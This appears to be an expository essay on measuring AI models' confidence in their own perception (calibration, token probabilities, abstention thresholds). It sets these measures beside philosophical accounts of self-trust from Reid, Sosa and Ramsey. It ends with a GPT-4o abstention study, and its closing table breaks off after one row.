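# Trust in one's own perception and confidence in AI models: what behaviour shows and what self-report shows

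## The question and the ways of measuring confidence

Language models answer questions in text, and vision-language models also answer questions about images. Both can report how sure they are of an answer. They can also act in ways that seem to depend on how sure they are, such as declining a question or looking up the answer. Researchers treat both the reports and the actions as evidence of how much a model trusts its own abilities, but the two sometimes conflict.

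Suppose a vision-language model receives a blurred photograph of a blue sky, with a caption that calls the sky grey. A researcher can ask the model how well it sees colours in blurred pictures, or ask what colour this sky is and how sure the model is of its answer. The researcher can also skip the questions about the model and offer it a choice: name the colour, request a sharper copy, or decline. If the model answers "blue" at once, despite the caption, it behaves as if it could see well enough to judge. Requesting the sharper copy suggests doubt, though the model might only be cautious, since even someone who is fairly sure may check when a mistake would be serious.

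Here, a faculty is a capacity that produces answers or beliefs. Sight, memory and reasoning are the usual human examples, and a model's counterparts are its image processing, recall and inference. A thinker who takes a faculty to be mostly right has a commitment to its reliability, though philosophers dispute whether merely tending to go along with the faculty is enough for such a commitment. One question is whether an observer can infer this commitment from choices like the ones above, or only from what the model says about itself. Another is whether the model's words and choices, when both are available, indicate the same commitment. A model could say that it sees blurred pictures badly and still answer "blue" every time without requesting a better copy. It would then be unclear whether to believe its statement or its behaviour, or even whether the two concern the same thing.

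### Confidence, trust and reliability

The photograph case involves confidence, trust and reliability, which are easy to confuse. Confidence concerns one answer; for example, the model may be 90% sure that this sky is blue. Trust concerns a faculty over many answers, so here it would be the model's estimate of how often it gets colours right in blurred pictures. Reliability is how often the model actually gets them right. A model could trust its colour vision but be unsure of this sky because the blur is unusually heavy. It could also be sure of every answer without having formed any view about its colour vision in general, so confident answers alone do not show whether the model trusts that faculty.

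Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, call confidence in one decision "local" and a person's estimate of their performance on a whole task "global". *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one exam answer feeds into an estimate of their performance on the whole exam, and from there into an estimate of their academic aptitude.

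In the first experiment by Rouault and colleagues, 29 people judged which of two boxes held more dots. Each block of 24 trials mixed two tasks. Each task was either easy or hard, and either told people after each answer whether they were right or gave no feedback. At the end of the block, people chose the task whose score would set a cash bonus and rated their ability at both. They chose the tasks without feedback less often and rated themselves lower on them, although they were just as accurate without feedback. They even tended to choose a hard task with feedback over an easy one without it, although they averaged 67% correct on hard tasks and 85% on easy ones. The experiment is also a small human precedent for comparing self-reports with choices. In 72% of blocks, people gave the higher rating to the task they chose.

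Most work on language models measures confidence in single answers. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, instead ask models directly how much they trust their own perception. Before a model answers anything, they describe a kind of visual task, show two example questions with their images, and ask what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind the model would get right. They then compare the prediction with the model's score. GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model, predicted 82% on mathematics problems posed in pictures and scored 52%.

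### Three measures of confidence in an answer

The most direct measure is stated confidence, the number or verbal grade that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) have the model end its analysis with a probability between 0 and 1, then restate the number alone so that a program can read it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show the model its earlier answer and offer ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Anyone who can question a model can collect stated confidence. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is the only measure outsiders can get for many widely used models. Stated confidence is also sensitive to the form of the question. Ghosh, Kumar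 and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five labels, and the two sets of replies barely correlated.

Answer-probability confidence bypasses what the model says. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the question about the sky has the options blue, grey and white, and the model assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its confidence in "blue" is 0.7. For answers in free text Pal and colleagues add a turn that asks whether the answer is true (T) or false (F), and compute

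P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to T and 0.2 to F, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This version is something of a hybrid, since the model still has to judge its own answer, but the researcher uses the probabilities of T and F and ignores which letter the model gives.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The score depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored the same answers in two contexts, and the average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

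Repeated sampling measures a model's confidence by how much its answers agree, without access to its probabilities and without asking it about itself. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Pal and colleagues take the answer a model gives with the randomness off, draw 100 more with it on, and have a second model judge which of them mean the same. If 83 of the 100 agree that the sky is blue, the confidence is 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues draw ten answers and also compute their semantic entropy, which measures how far the answers scatter in meaning. They sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, find the share p of each group, and add up −p log p over the groups. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same, and log 2, about 0.69, if they split evenly between "blue" and "grey".

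Only stated confidence is plainly a self-report. The other two measures describe how a model answers, or would answer, and neither involves a decision with anything at stake, such as giving up the chance to answer in exchange for a sharper picture. So comparing "confidence" with "behaviour" can mean different things depending on the measure. Pal and colleagues compared all three measures with what models did, and they find it a convincing objection that none of the three may be the belief on which a model acts.

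### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. Say a model answers 100 questions about photographs. It gives 80% confidence on fifty of them and is right on 35, which is 70%. On the other fifty it gives 60% and is right on 30, exactly as it should be. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of all answers:

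ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

In the example the gaps are 0.10 and 0, each bin holds half the answers, and the error is 0.05. Perfect calibration gives 0.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 means confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separates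 them perfectly.

A model can have a good calibration error and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues liken the stated confidence of their models to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. In their study, agreement among samples had a larger calibration error but was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Halving all five confidences in the example above has the opposite effect. Their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but average confidence is now 35% for a model that is right 60% of the time. Studies often correct confidence that is too high or too low overall after collecting it. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, divide a model's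 raw scores by a constant, which they choose on 1,000 separate questions to minimise the calibration error.

AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts whether a model will decline a question. The calculation is the same, except that answered questions replace right answers and declined questions replace wrong ones. Because both results are on the same scale, a researcher can compare how well a signal predicts correctness with how well it predicts willingness to answer.

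### Reading and changing internal states

Some studies look for confidence in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text or an image. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict some fact, such as whether the answer will be right. Its weights are fitted on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that fact, but not whether the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

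*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines activation steering as shifting a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs, without changing its parameters. To get a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues subtract the average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. They then add a multiple of this difference to see whether the model declines to answer less often, or subtract it to see whether the model declines more often.

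### Why the question is sharp for a learned system

A model learns to talk about confidence from human text. When someone writes "I'm fairly sure" on a web page, the phrase describes that person's confidence, given what they know. A model that learns to continue such text well learns where people use the phrase, but this training does not require the phrase to match how often the model itself is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar suspicion, that the confidence scores models state come from mimicry of the training text and do not reflect the models' uncertainty.

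Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to test the suspicion that a model's stated confidence depends more on training texts about confidence than on texts about the subject. They used models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved texts that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled only the request for a confidence score, then estimated which set had more influence on the number the model gave. The texts about confidence had more influence in OLMo2-13B, while the texts about the subject had more in the smaller OLMo2-7B. These estimates are noisy for any single example, and the results support the suspicion for some models but not as a general rule.

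Unlike stated percentages, answer probabilities are trained directly when a model learns to predict text. The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit this. They tested six models before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the models' stated percentages had an average calibration error of about 0.39, compared with 0.10 for the probability they put on "true" when asked about the same answers. The later training made the stated percentages less well calibrated in all six models. Drawing on earlier work, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute this partly to the systems that score replies during this training, which tend to favour confident replies whether or not they are right.

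So what a model says about its confidence may not match whatever guides its choices. But training shapes the choices as well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess the better policy. A model that names the colour of the sky in every blurred image and never requests a sharper copy may have learned that policy, however much or little it trusts its own perception.

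## Whether relying on perception amounts to believing it reliable

Someone who sees a red light and brakes is relying on their eyesight, probably without thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about whether that person also believes their eyesight is mostly right. If relying on it is enough for the belief, braking shows that the person has it, but if the belief also requires a judgement about their eyesight, braking is at best evidence of it.

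### Commitment shown in use

In *Judgment*, an essay of 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gives the classic statement of the view that relying on one's faculties amounts to believing them reliable. The seventh of his first principles, which are truths that people accept without proof, is that the natural faculties by which people tell truth from error are not fallacious. Nobody can prove this, because anyone who assesses a proof has to trust their own reasoning. Reid compares the attempt to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. He observes that people hardly ever think about this principle unless they are discussing scepticism, but holds that it still governs their opinions. Whenever they accept something as evident, they take the truth of their faculties for granted, and it is "as it were" one of their premises.

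Much of Reid's evidence is behavioural. Sceptics who deny the general principle still argue, refute and reach conclusions, so they rely on the faculties they say they doubt. Reid treats this behaviour as better evidence of what they believe than their stated doubts. But he calls the principle a premise only "as it were", and the qualification matters. A premise is normally something a person has considered and accepted, and by Reid's own account most people never consider this one. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, adds that Reid slides from single beliefs being evident to the general principle being evident. "There is a tree in front of me" is evident to someone looking at a tree, but nothing in that experience makes it evident that sight is generally reliable. Even if accepting the single belief involves implicitly accepting the principle, the principle may not be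 evident in the same way.

The contemporary epistemologist Richard Foley keeps Reid's point about proof but does not need the claim that the principle is evident. *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others* (Fricker, 2014) explains Foley's view that most people trust their faculties although they cannot defend them without using them. For Foley, the resulting beliefs are rational if they would survive the person's own critical reflection. Fricker thinks this starting point needs more support, and argues that a person who wants any beliefs at all has to use the faculties they have, so using them cannot be wrong. This argument permits people to rely on sight but gives them no reason to think it reliable. It also leaves open whether they do think so, since someone could keep using a faculty they had no view about simply because they had no other.

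### Reliance without belief

*Epistemic Self-Trust* (Dormandy, 2020) defines reliance in a way that does not require belief. A person relies on something for a result if they plan their actions on the premise that it will deliver, and would be worse off if it did not. Someone fleeing an enemy may cross a rickety bridge because there is no other way out, even if they think it will probably collapse. The premise that the bridge will hold can be a hope, or something close to pretence.

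The example depends on there being only one bridge. If there were a stone bridge ten metres away, choosing the rickety one would be good evidence that the person thought it sound. Choices are more informative when the person turned down a good alternative, and people seldom have a good alternative to sight. Someone crossing a busy road has no good substitute for their eyes, so the enormous amount of everyday reliance on sight is weaker evidence that people believe it reliable than it first appears.

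Dormandy thinks that trust is more than reliance. A person who trusts a friend supposes that the friend will come through because the friend cares, and holds the friend to a standard, so a careless failure feels like betrayal. Since eyesight cannot care about anyone, Dormandy concludes that self-trust is trust in oneself as a person, who decides where to look, whether to get glasses and which evidence to reconsider.

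In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski gives self-trust three components: an epistemic one, believing that one's faculties will lead to the truth; an affective one, feeling trust towards them; and a behavioural one, treating them as trustworthy. Dormandy quotes Zagzebski's comparison of this attitude to "trusting my car". A driver who dreads an old car and expects it to break down, but drives it to work because there is no other, shows only the behavioural component.

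Of these two accounts, only Zagzebski's makes a belief in reliability part of self-trust. Dormandy allows that people can trust someone without believing that person will prove reliable, much as they can cross a bridge without believing it will hold. So showing that someone trusts themselves in Dormandy's sense would not show that they believe their sight is reliable.

### Knowing without a view of one's own faculties

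Ernest Sosa and Tyler Burge, two influential philosophers of knowledge, deny that people must believe their perception is reliable in order to know what they see.

*Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of Sosa's work, presents his view through archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. Beliefs can be apt in the same way, when they are true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls this animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the original belief is apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K+ for reflective knowledge, then

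K+(p) ↔ K(K(p)).

For Sosa, a dog that sees a cat, and is right because it has good eyes, has animal knowledge that there is a cat. A person who also judges, competently and correctly, that the light is good enough to recognise a cat has reflective knowledge. At this second level, however, Sosa also allows a person to aptly take something for granted instead of believing it. In later work he says that a competent person can assume, without negligence, that perceptions are usually accurate. This raises the same difficulty as Reid's "as it were", because it is still unclear what a person has to do, or be ready to do, to take the accuracy of their perception for granted.

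Burge argues in *Entitlement* that ordinary perceptual beliefs can have warrant without a second-level belief that perception is reliable. A belief needs warrant to be knowledge. Burge calls warrant that comes from reasons justification, but perceptual beliefs mainly have entitlement, which is "warrant without reason". The perceiver needs a competence that tends to produce true beliefs, but doesn't need an argument for that competence. If a sound visual system meets a misleading scene, the resulting belief can be false and still have warrant.

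Burge holds that a belief is defective if the believer fails to take account of accessible information against it. Someone who can reflect on their beliefs also falls short if they don't reflect when doing so would bear on a belief's warrant. On this view, a perceiver can do everything right without having any opinion about perception, as long as they respond to evidence when it turns up. If so, people's knowledge of what they see does not prove that they believe their sight is reliable.

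### From accepting appearances to a belief about sight

Most sighted people are disposed to accept that something is blue if it looks blue. There are several problems with inferring from this that they believe their colour vision is reliable.

A thermostat has a conditional disposition too. It switches on the heating if its sensor registers less than 18 degrees, but few people would say that it has an opinion about its sensor. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) examines Keith Lehrer's case of a person with a similar device in his head. A surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the figure. He accepts these thoughts without checking a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know that it is 104 degrees, even when it is. Truetemp also seems to have no view about the implant's reliability, since he does not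 know that it exists.

One reply is that Truetemp, unlike a thermostat, accepts that the temperature is what he thinks it is. Nagel distinguishes this acceptance from merely thinking of a temperature, and argues that a self-conscious person who accepts puzzling thoughts without checking them is using a poor method, however good the device. The reply has some force, because people can normally withhold acceptance, and not withholding it might express a view of the source. But in Lehrer's story the implant causes the acceptance as well as the thought. If nothing could have stopped Truetemp from accepting the figure, his acceptance is no better evidence of a view about its source than a thermostat's click is.

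Another problem is that many single acceptances may not add up to a generalisation. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses an example by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne reads her car's fuel gauge every day without ever having checked it. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. She does the same each day, whatever the gauge reads. After ten days she has ten successes and no failures, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. White, a philosopher at MIT, describes someone who does it with coloured cards, judging each card to be the colour it looks and concluding that their colour vision must be excellent. This procedure could not have revealed a mismatch, however bad the gauge or the eyes were. Alston notes that the wider use of people's faculties, by contrast, could have given them reasons for distrust,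 for example if a science of perception had found no regular connection between perceptual beliefs and the facts.

Stewart Cohen calls the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. One could rule out bootstrapping by requiring that a source gives a person knowledge only if they know it is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* notes that many philosophers reject this requirement. They therefore allow what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which a person gets from a source before knowing that the source is reliable, but they then have to explain what Roxanne does wrong. *Easy knowledge* (2005) offers a solution that keeps basic knowledge without Sosa's two grades, on which Cohen's own solution relies. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp 2013) argues that a total ban on bootstrapping would go too far and that modest restrictions are enough. According to *Easy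 Knowledge Revisited* (2025), a total ban is hard to defend because, if a method of forming beliefs is legitimate, it is not obvious why people may not use it to certify itself.

This debate is about evidence, but it also bears on whether relying on a source commits someone to believing it reliable. Roxanne treats the gauge's reliability as something she discovered on the tenth day. If relying on the gauge were the same as believing it reliable, she would have believed this from the start.

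Degrees of confidence give the other side a better argument. Suppose someone looks at 100 cards and is 90% confident of the colour of each. The number of answers they should expect to be right is the sum of the separate probabilities,

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀ = 100 × 0.9 = 90,

and this holds whether or not their errors are independent. To be consistent, they have to expect about 90 right answers. In this sense their separate judgements do commit them to a view about their colour vision. They may never have done the sum, though, and when asked they might guess 60. The sum also covers only these cards, not cards they have yet to see in worse light. So "commitment" can mean what someone has to accept to be consistent, or it can mean what they actually think. Single judgements can establish the former for the cases they cover, but they do not establish the latter.

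The remaining problem is a regress. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises A and B of a simple valid argument but not its conclusion, Z. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. The usual lesson is that thinkers need rules they simply follow as well as premises they believe. Likewise, people cannot always need to believe "if it looks blue, it is blue" before they can judge by looking, because someone with that belief would still need a disposition to act on it. Cohen's requirement leads to a similar difficulty, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* identifies as a version of the problem of the criterion. We can find out that a source is reliable only by using some source, and the requirement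 applies to that source too.

A defender of Reid can answer that the regress arises only if the belief has to come before the reliance. If taking sight to be reliable consists in relying on it, no prior belief is needed. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, also treats priority as the central issue in the debate about easy knowledge, and criticises Cohen for focusing instead on whether people know that their faculties are reliable. This answer avoids the regress, but unless the reliance must have some further feature, it again implies that a thermostat takes its sensor to be reliable.

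### Dispositions that go beyond bare reliance

A birdwatcher at dusk might have several such features. At a minimum, she writes "kite" whenever a bird looks like a kite. This is bare reliance, and a camera with recognition software could do the same.

Suppose the birdwatcher also stops identifying birds when someone tells her that her binoculars are faulty. Her judgements then depend on evidence about the binoculars as well as on what she sees through them. One such response is weak evidence that she has a belief about their reliability, since a boiler with a fault detector also shuts down. The evidence is stronger if she would also stop after seeing two different birds in the same spot a second apart, or after remembering that she got ten birds wrong last week. The more varied the evidence that stops her, the harder it is to explain her behaviour by a separate trigger for each kind.

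She may also look again when the view is poor, without anyone telling her to. She then treats her sight as better in some conditions than in others. But she might be responding to the mist rather than to her own accuracy, and only a response to her accuracy would be self-monitoring.

Weighing her own sight against another person's word is more informative, because it can yield a number. Say that kites and buzzards are equally common, and that the watcher and her companion make independent mistakes. She is right with probability r and the companion with probability q. If they disagree, the odds in favour of her answer are

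[r / (1 − r)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)].

With r = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the odds that she is right are 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so she should keep her answer. The odds are even when q equals r. An observer can therefore pair her with companions of different known accuracy and note when she begins to defer. If she defers only to companions who are right more than 70% of the time, she acts as if her own sight were right 70% of the time. Researchers estimate comparable weightings for vision-language models.

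Weighting sight by its usual error does not require a belief about sight. A phone can combine satellite signals with motion-sensor readings and weight each by its usual error, using a formula that engineers built in. People also need not treat others' eyes like their own, though Foley and Zagzebski argue that consistency requires anyone who trusts their own faculties to give other people's some initial trust. Fricker rejects this argument and holds that trust in others usually rests on evidence about those particular people.

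Finally, the watcher might predict her own errors, saying before she goes out that she will misidentify about three birds in ten after sunset. Unlike her statements in the other cases, this one is about her sight, not about birds. But the prediction may not affect what she does. She could have read the figure in an article about birdwatchers in general and still write "kite" without a second look. Conversely, a watcher who adjusts to the light perfectly might be unable to give any figure.

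Acting on appearances shows only reliance. Stopping, looking again and weighing testimony show that the reliance responds to evidence, and they show this better when the range of evidence is wider. Predicting errors comes closest to endorsement, but it should count as endorsement only if the same estimate also guides the other behaviours. The watcher who expects three errors in ten should look again more often after sunset, and should defer to a companion who is right nine times in ten. Sosa similarly requires, for the highest grades of knowledge, that a person's assessment of their own risk of error guide their judgement.

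### When word and deed conflict

Suppose the birdwatcher says her sight is poor at dusk, yet names every bird without hesitation and turns down offers of help. Whether she believes her sight is reliable then depends on what belief is.

On dispositional accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, think and feel as a believer typically would. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends such an account, argues that people often have only some of these dispositions and are then in between believing and not believing. His example is Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to people show a bias. In Schwitzgebel's view, there is no hidden fact about what Juliet really believes. Likewise, once an observer had described what the birdwatcher says and does, there would be nothing left to discover about her belief. It would then be a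 mistake to ask whether to believe her words or her behaviour, although it would still matter which of them predicts what she does next.

Other philosophers give priority to sincere judgement. They would say that she believes her sight is poor, because that is her answer when she considers the question, and that she acts from habit or carelessness. This view fits the way people hold one another to what they say. But it also implies that one of Reid's sceptics, who denies that the senses are trustworthy and then steps out of the way of a carriage, does not believe in the senses at all, which is hard to accept.

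Two different states may also be involved. Tamar Gendler describes people who tremble when they step onto a glass walkway high above a canyon, even though they believe it is safe. She attributes the trembling to an "alief", an automatic combination of an impression, a feeling and an urge to act, which can persist whatever the person believes. Sosa instead distinguishes functional beliefs, which guide everyday behaviour without conscious thought, from judgmental beliefs, which are deliberate answers to a question.

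Evidence can help decide between these two descriptions, because an alief can persist despite it, whereas a functional belief is supposed to represent things accurately. If, after a long run of proven mistakes, the birdwatcher still names birds immediately, habit or alief better explains her behaviour. If she slows down as the mistakes mount but describes her sight in the same words as before, she probably has a functional belief about it that she does not report.

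### Whether language models have degrees of confidence

All of these accounts were made for creatures that have beliefs. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether language models have credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions. They conclude that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, that models plausibly have credences but this has not been proven, and that the usual measurements might miss them even if they exist.

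Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they call a model confident. They rule out two other readings of a sentence like "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*." It cannot just be shorthand for the probability of the next token, since it is about a film. Nor is it just a way of describing a useful number that engineers have extracted, since many researchers say they want honest models, and a model can report its confidence honestly only if it has some. This argument is about what researchers mean, and they could all be wrong that models have confidence.

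Whether credences exist depends largely on what they are supposed to be. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour, while behaviourists treat them as constructs that a theorist derives from choices. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with a unique set of credences. Keeling and Street take research on language models to be about credences in the mentalist sense, because it relies on reports and answer frequencies rather than consistent patterns of choice. They don't count the models' reports as evidence that credences exist, since the reports could be mimicry. They look instead for abilities that credences would best explain, such as navigating an environment described in text, though statistical patterns in language might also explain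 those abilities. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but a state that correlates with truth might not be a belief, and even if it is, it might not come in degrees.

Keeling and Street also find problems with measuring a model's credence. A stated confidence comes from random sampling, so a model with a credence of 75% could reply "60%". The results of repeated sampling depend on the temperature and on which tokens the researcher allows. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and allowing every token, but they find no account of why the spread of answers should then match a credence. Researchers can also use the probabilities of a model's answers, but these belong to tokens rather than propositions, so a rule is needed to link the two. For example, a model asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* might assign 0.5 to "Yes",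 0.1 to other words for yes, 0.2 to "No", 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.5. Adding its synonyms gives 0.6. Dividing that sum by the total for yes and no gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which is essentially the formula that Pal and colleagues use with T and F. All three rules ignore "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it. The probabilities also change when the researcher rewords the question.

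The randomness of a single reply is a reason to average many replies, and Keeling and Street accept that human reports of confidence vary too. People also answer differently when a question is reworded, and few would conclude from this that people have no degrees of confidence. A more serious objection is that there is no account of how a credence would show up in the spread of answers, because averaging does not supply one.

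Choices with something at stake are also difficult to use as evidence of credences. For a mentalist, such a choice is evidence of a credence only if the credence helped to cause it, so an experimenter would want to change the model's confidence and see whether the choice changed. A behaviourist can read credences off choices, but a single refusal to answer is not enough, because Savage's theorem derives credences and utilities together from a whole pattern of preferences.

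## Telling how sure a model is from how cautious it is

A model that declines a question may doubt its answer. It may also be fairly sure of the answer but have a policy of answering only when it is almost certain. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts c points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. A model whose confidence in its answer is p can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. That is more than zero only if

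p > c / (1 + c).

The model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3, and more than 99% sure if the penalty is 100. The confidence below which a model abstains is its caution threshold.

Suppose one model is 70% sure that the sky in a blurred photograph is blue but answers only when it is more than 77% sure. Another is 40% sure and has a threshold of 50%. Both decline to answer, and an observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell which model is which. Yet the first acts as if a wrong answer were about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good, while the second gives them equal weight. More questions of the same kind do not help. If a model declines to answer for 60 photographs out of 100, its confidence was below its threshold on those 60, but raising the threshold and every confidence by the same amount would leave all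 100 decisions unchanged.

Announcing the penalty does not solve the problem either, because the formula gives the threshold for a model that acts only to maximize its score. Training may have given a model a habit of answering or declining that an announced penalty hardly affects.

### Ramsey's bets

The systematic use of bets to measure belief goes back to *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931), written in 1926. Ramsey treats a degree of belief as a disposition that causes actions, so we can measure it by how willing a person is to act or bet on it. Someone who will risk up to £3 to win £1 if it rains is 75% sure of rain, at least if each pound matters equally to them.

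That last condition often fails, so Ramsey's method works out what outcomes are worth to a person along with what the person believes. It assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own lights. It also needs an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything else. Whether a coin in a sealed box shows heads is a plausible example. Suppose someone would rather have a holiday than a book. They can have the holiday if the coin shows heads and the book if not, or the other way round, and they don't mind which. If b is their belief in heads, and H and B are the values of the holiday and the book, then

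bH + (1 − b)B = bB + (1 − b)H.

*Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows that this can hold only if b is 0.5, because H and B differ. We can then use the even-chance proposition to compare values. If the person is indifferent between a bicycle for certain and an even chance of the holiday or the book, the bicycle's value is exactly halfway between the values of the other two.

Once outcomes have values, Ramsey's method can measure belief in any proposition. If a person is indifferent between an outcome worth α for certain and a gamble worth β if the proposition is true and γ if it is false, their belief in the proposition is (α − γ) / (β − γ). In the test above, abstaining is worth 0, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −c, which gives c / (1 + c). The threshold formula is therefore Ramsey's measure of belief for a question on which the model is indifferent between answering and abstaining.

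Without the assumptions about value, the same choices are compatible with other beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. If money is worth the same to them in either case, their belief in rain is 50%. If they would need a taxi in the rain, and money would be worth twice as much to them then, their indifference implies that 2b = 1 − b, where b is their belief in rain, so b is one third. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions, but a theorem of this kind still requires a person's choices to fit together in a regular way. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of his own essay with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

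Some researchers offer bets to language models, but few measure how much a model values different outcomes, as Ramsey's method requires. Another approach is to measure the model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, and then find how confident it must be to answer.

### Measuring confidence before allowing abstention

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took this approach in a four-phase experiment. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gave each one four answer options. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options range in plausibility from another researcher to "Golden Gate".

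In phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it picked, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% right. Phase 2 used the same questions but added the option not to answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%.

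Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, to see whether phase 1 confidence predicted phase 2 abstention. In its simplest form,

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C)),

where C is phase 1 confidence. The slope β₁ shows how strongly abstention depends on confidence. The midpoint, −β₀/β₁, is the confidence at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer, and it serves as an estimate of the caution threshold. For GPT-4o the slope was −4.87, and Kumaran and colleagues put the midpoint at about 77%. With these values the curve gives about 79% abstention at a confidence of 0.5 and 35% at 0.9, so GPT-4o became gradually more willing to answer and had no sharp cut-off.

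The slope is more certain than the midpoint. In the fit that uses confidence alone, the intercept β₀ is 2.746, which puts the midpoint at 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The 77% matches a larger fit that includes other features of the questions and has a slope of −5.26. If the midpoint were 56%, GPT-4o would abstain about 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and 16% at 0.9. The two midpoints give very different estimates of how cautious GPT-4o is, but in both cases it abstains less when it is more confident.

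A model might abstain because of something that is merely correlated with its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested three such explanations: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence predicted abstention far better than any of them, and in a fit with all the predictors, its effect was about nine times the next largest. Confidence alone still left much unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate does and 1 means predicting perfectly.

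They ran the same phases on three other models. The fits for these three also include question difficulty.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed | Midpoint | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | −4.87 |
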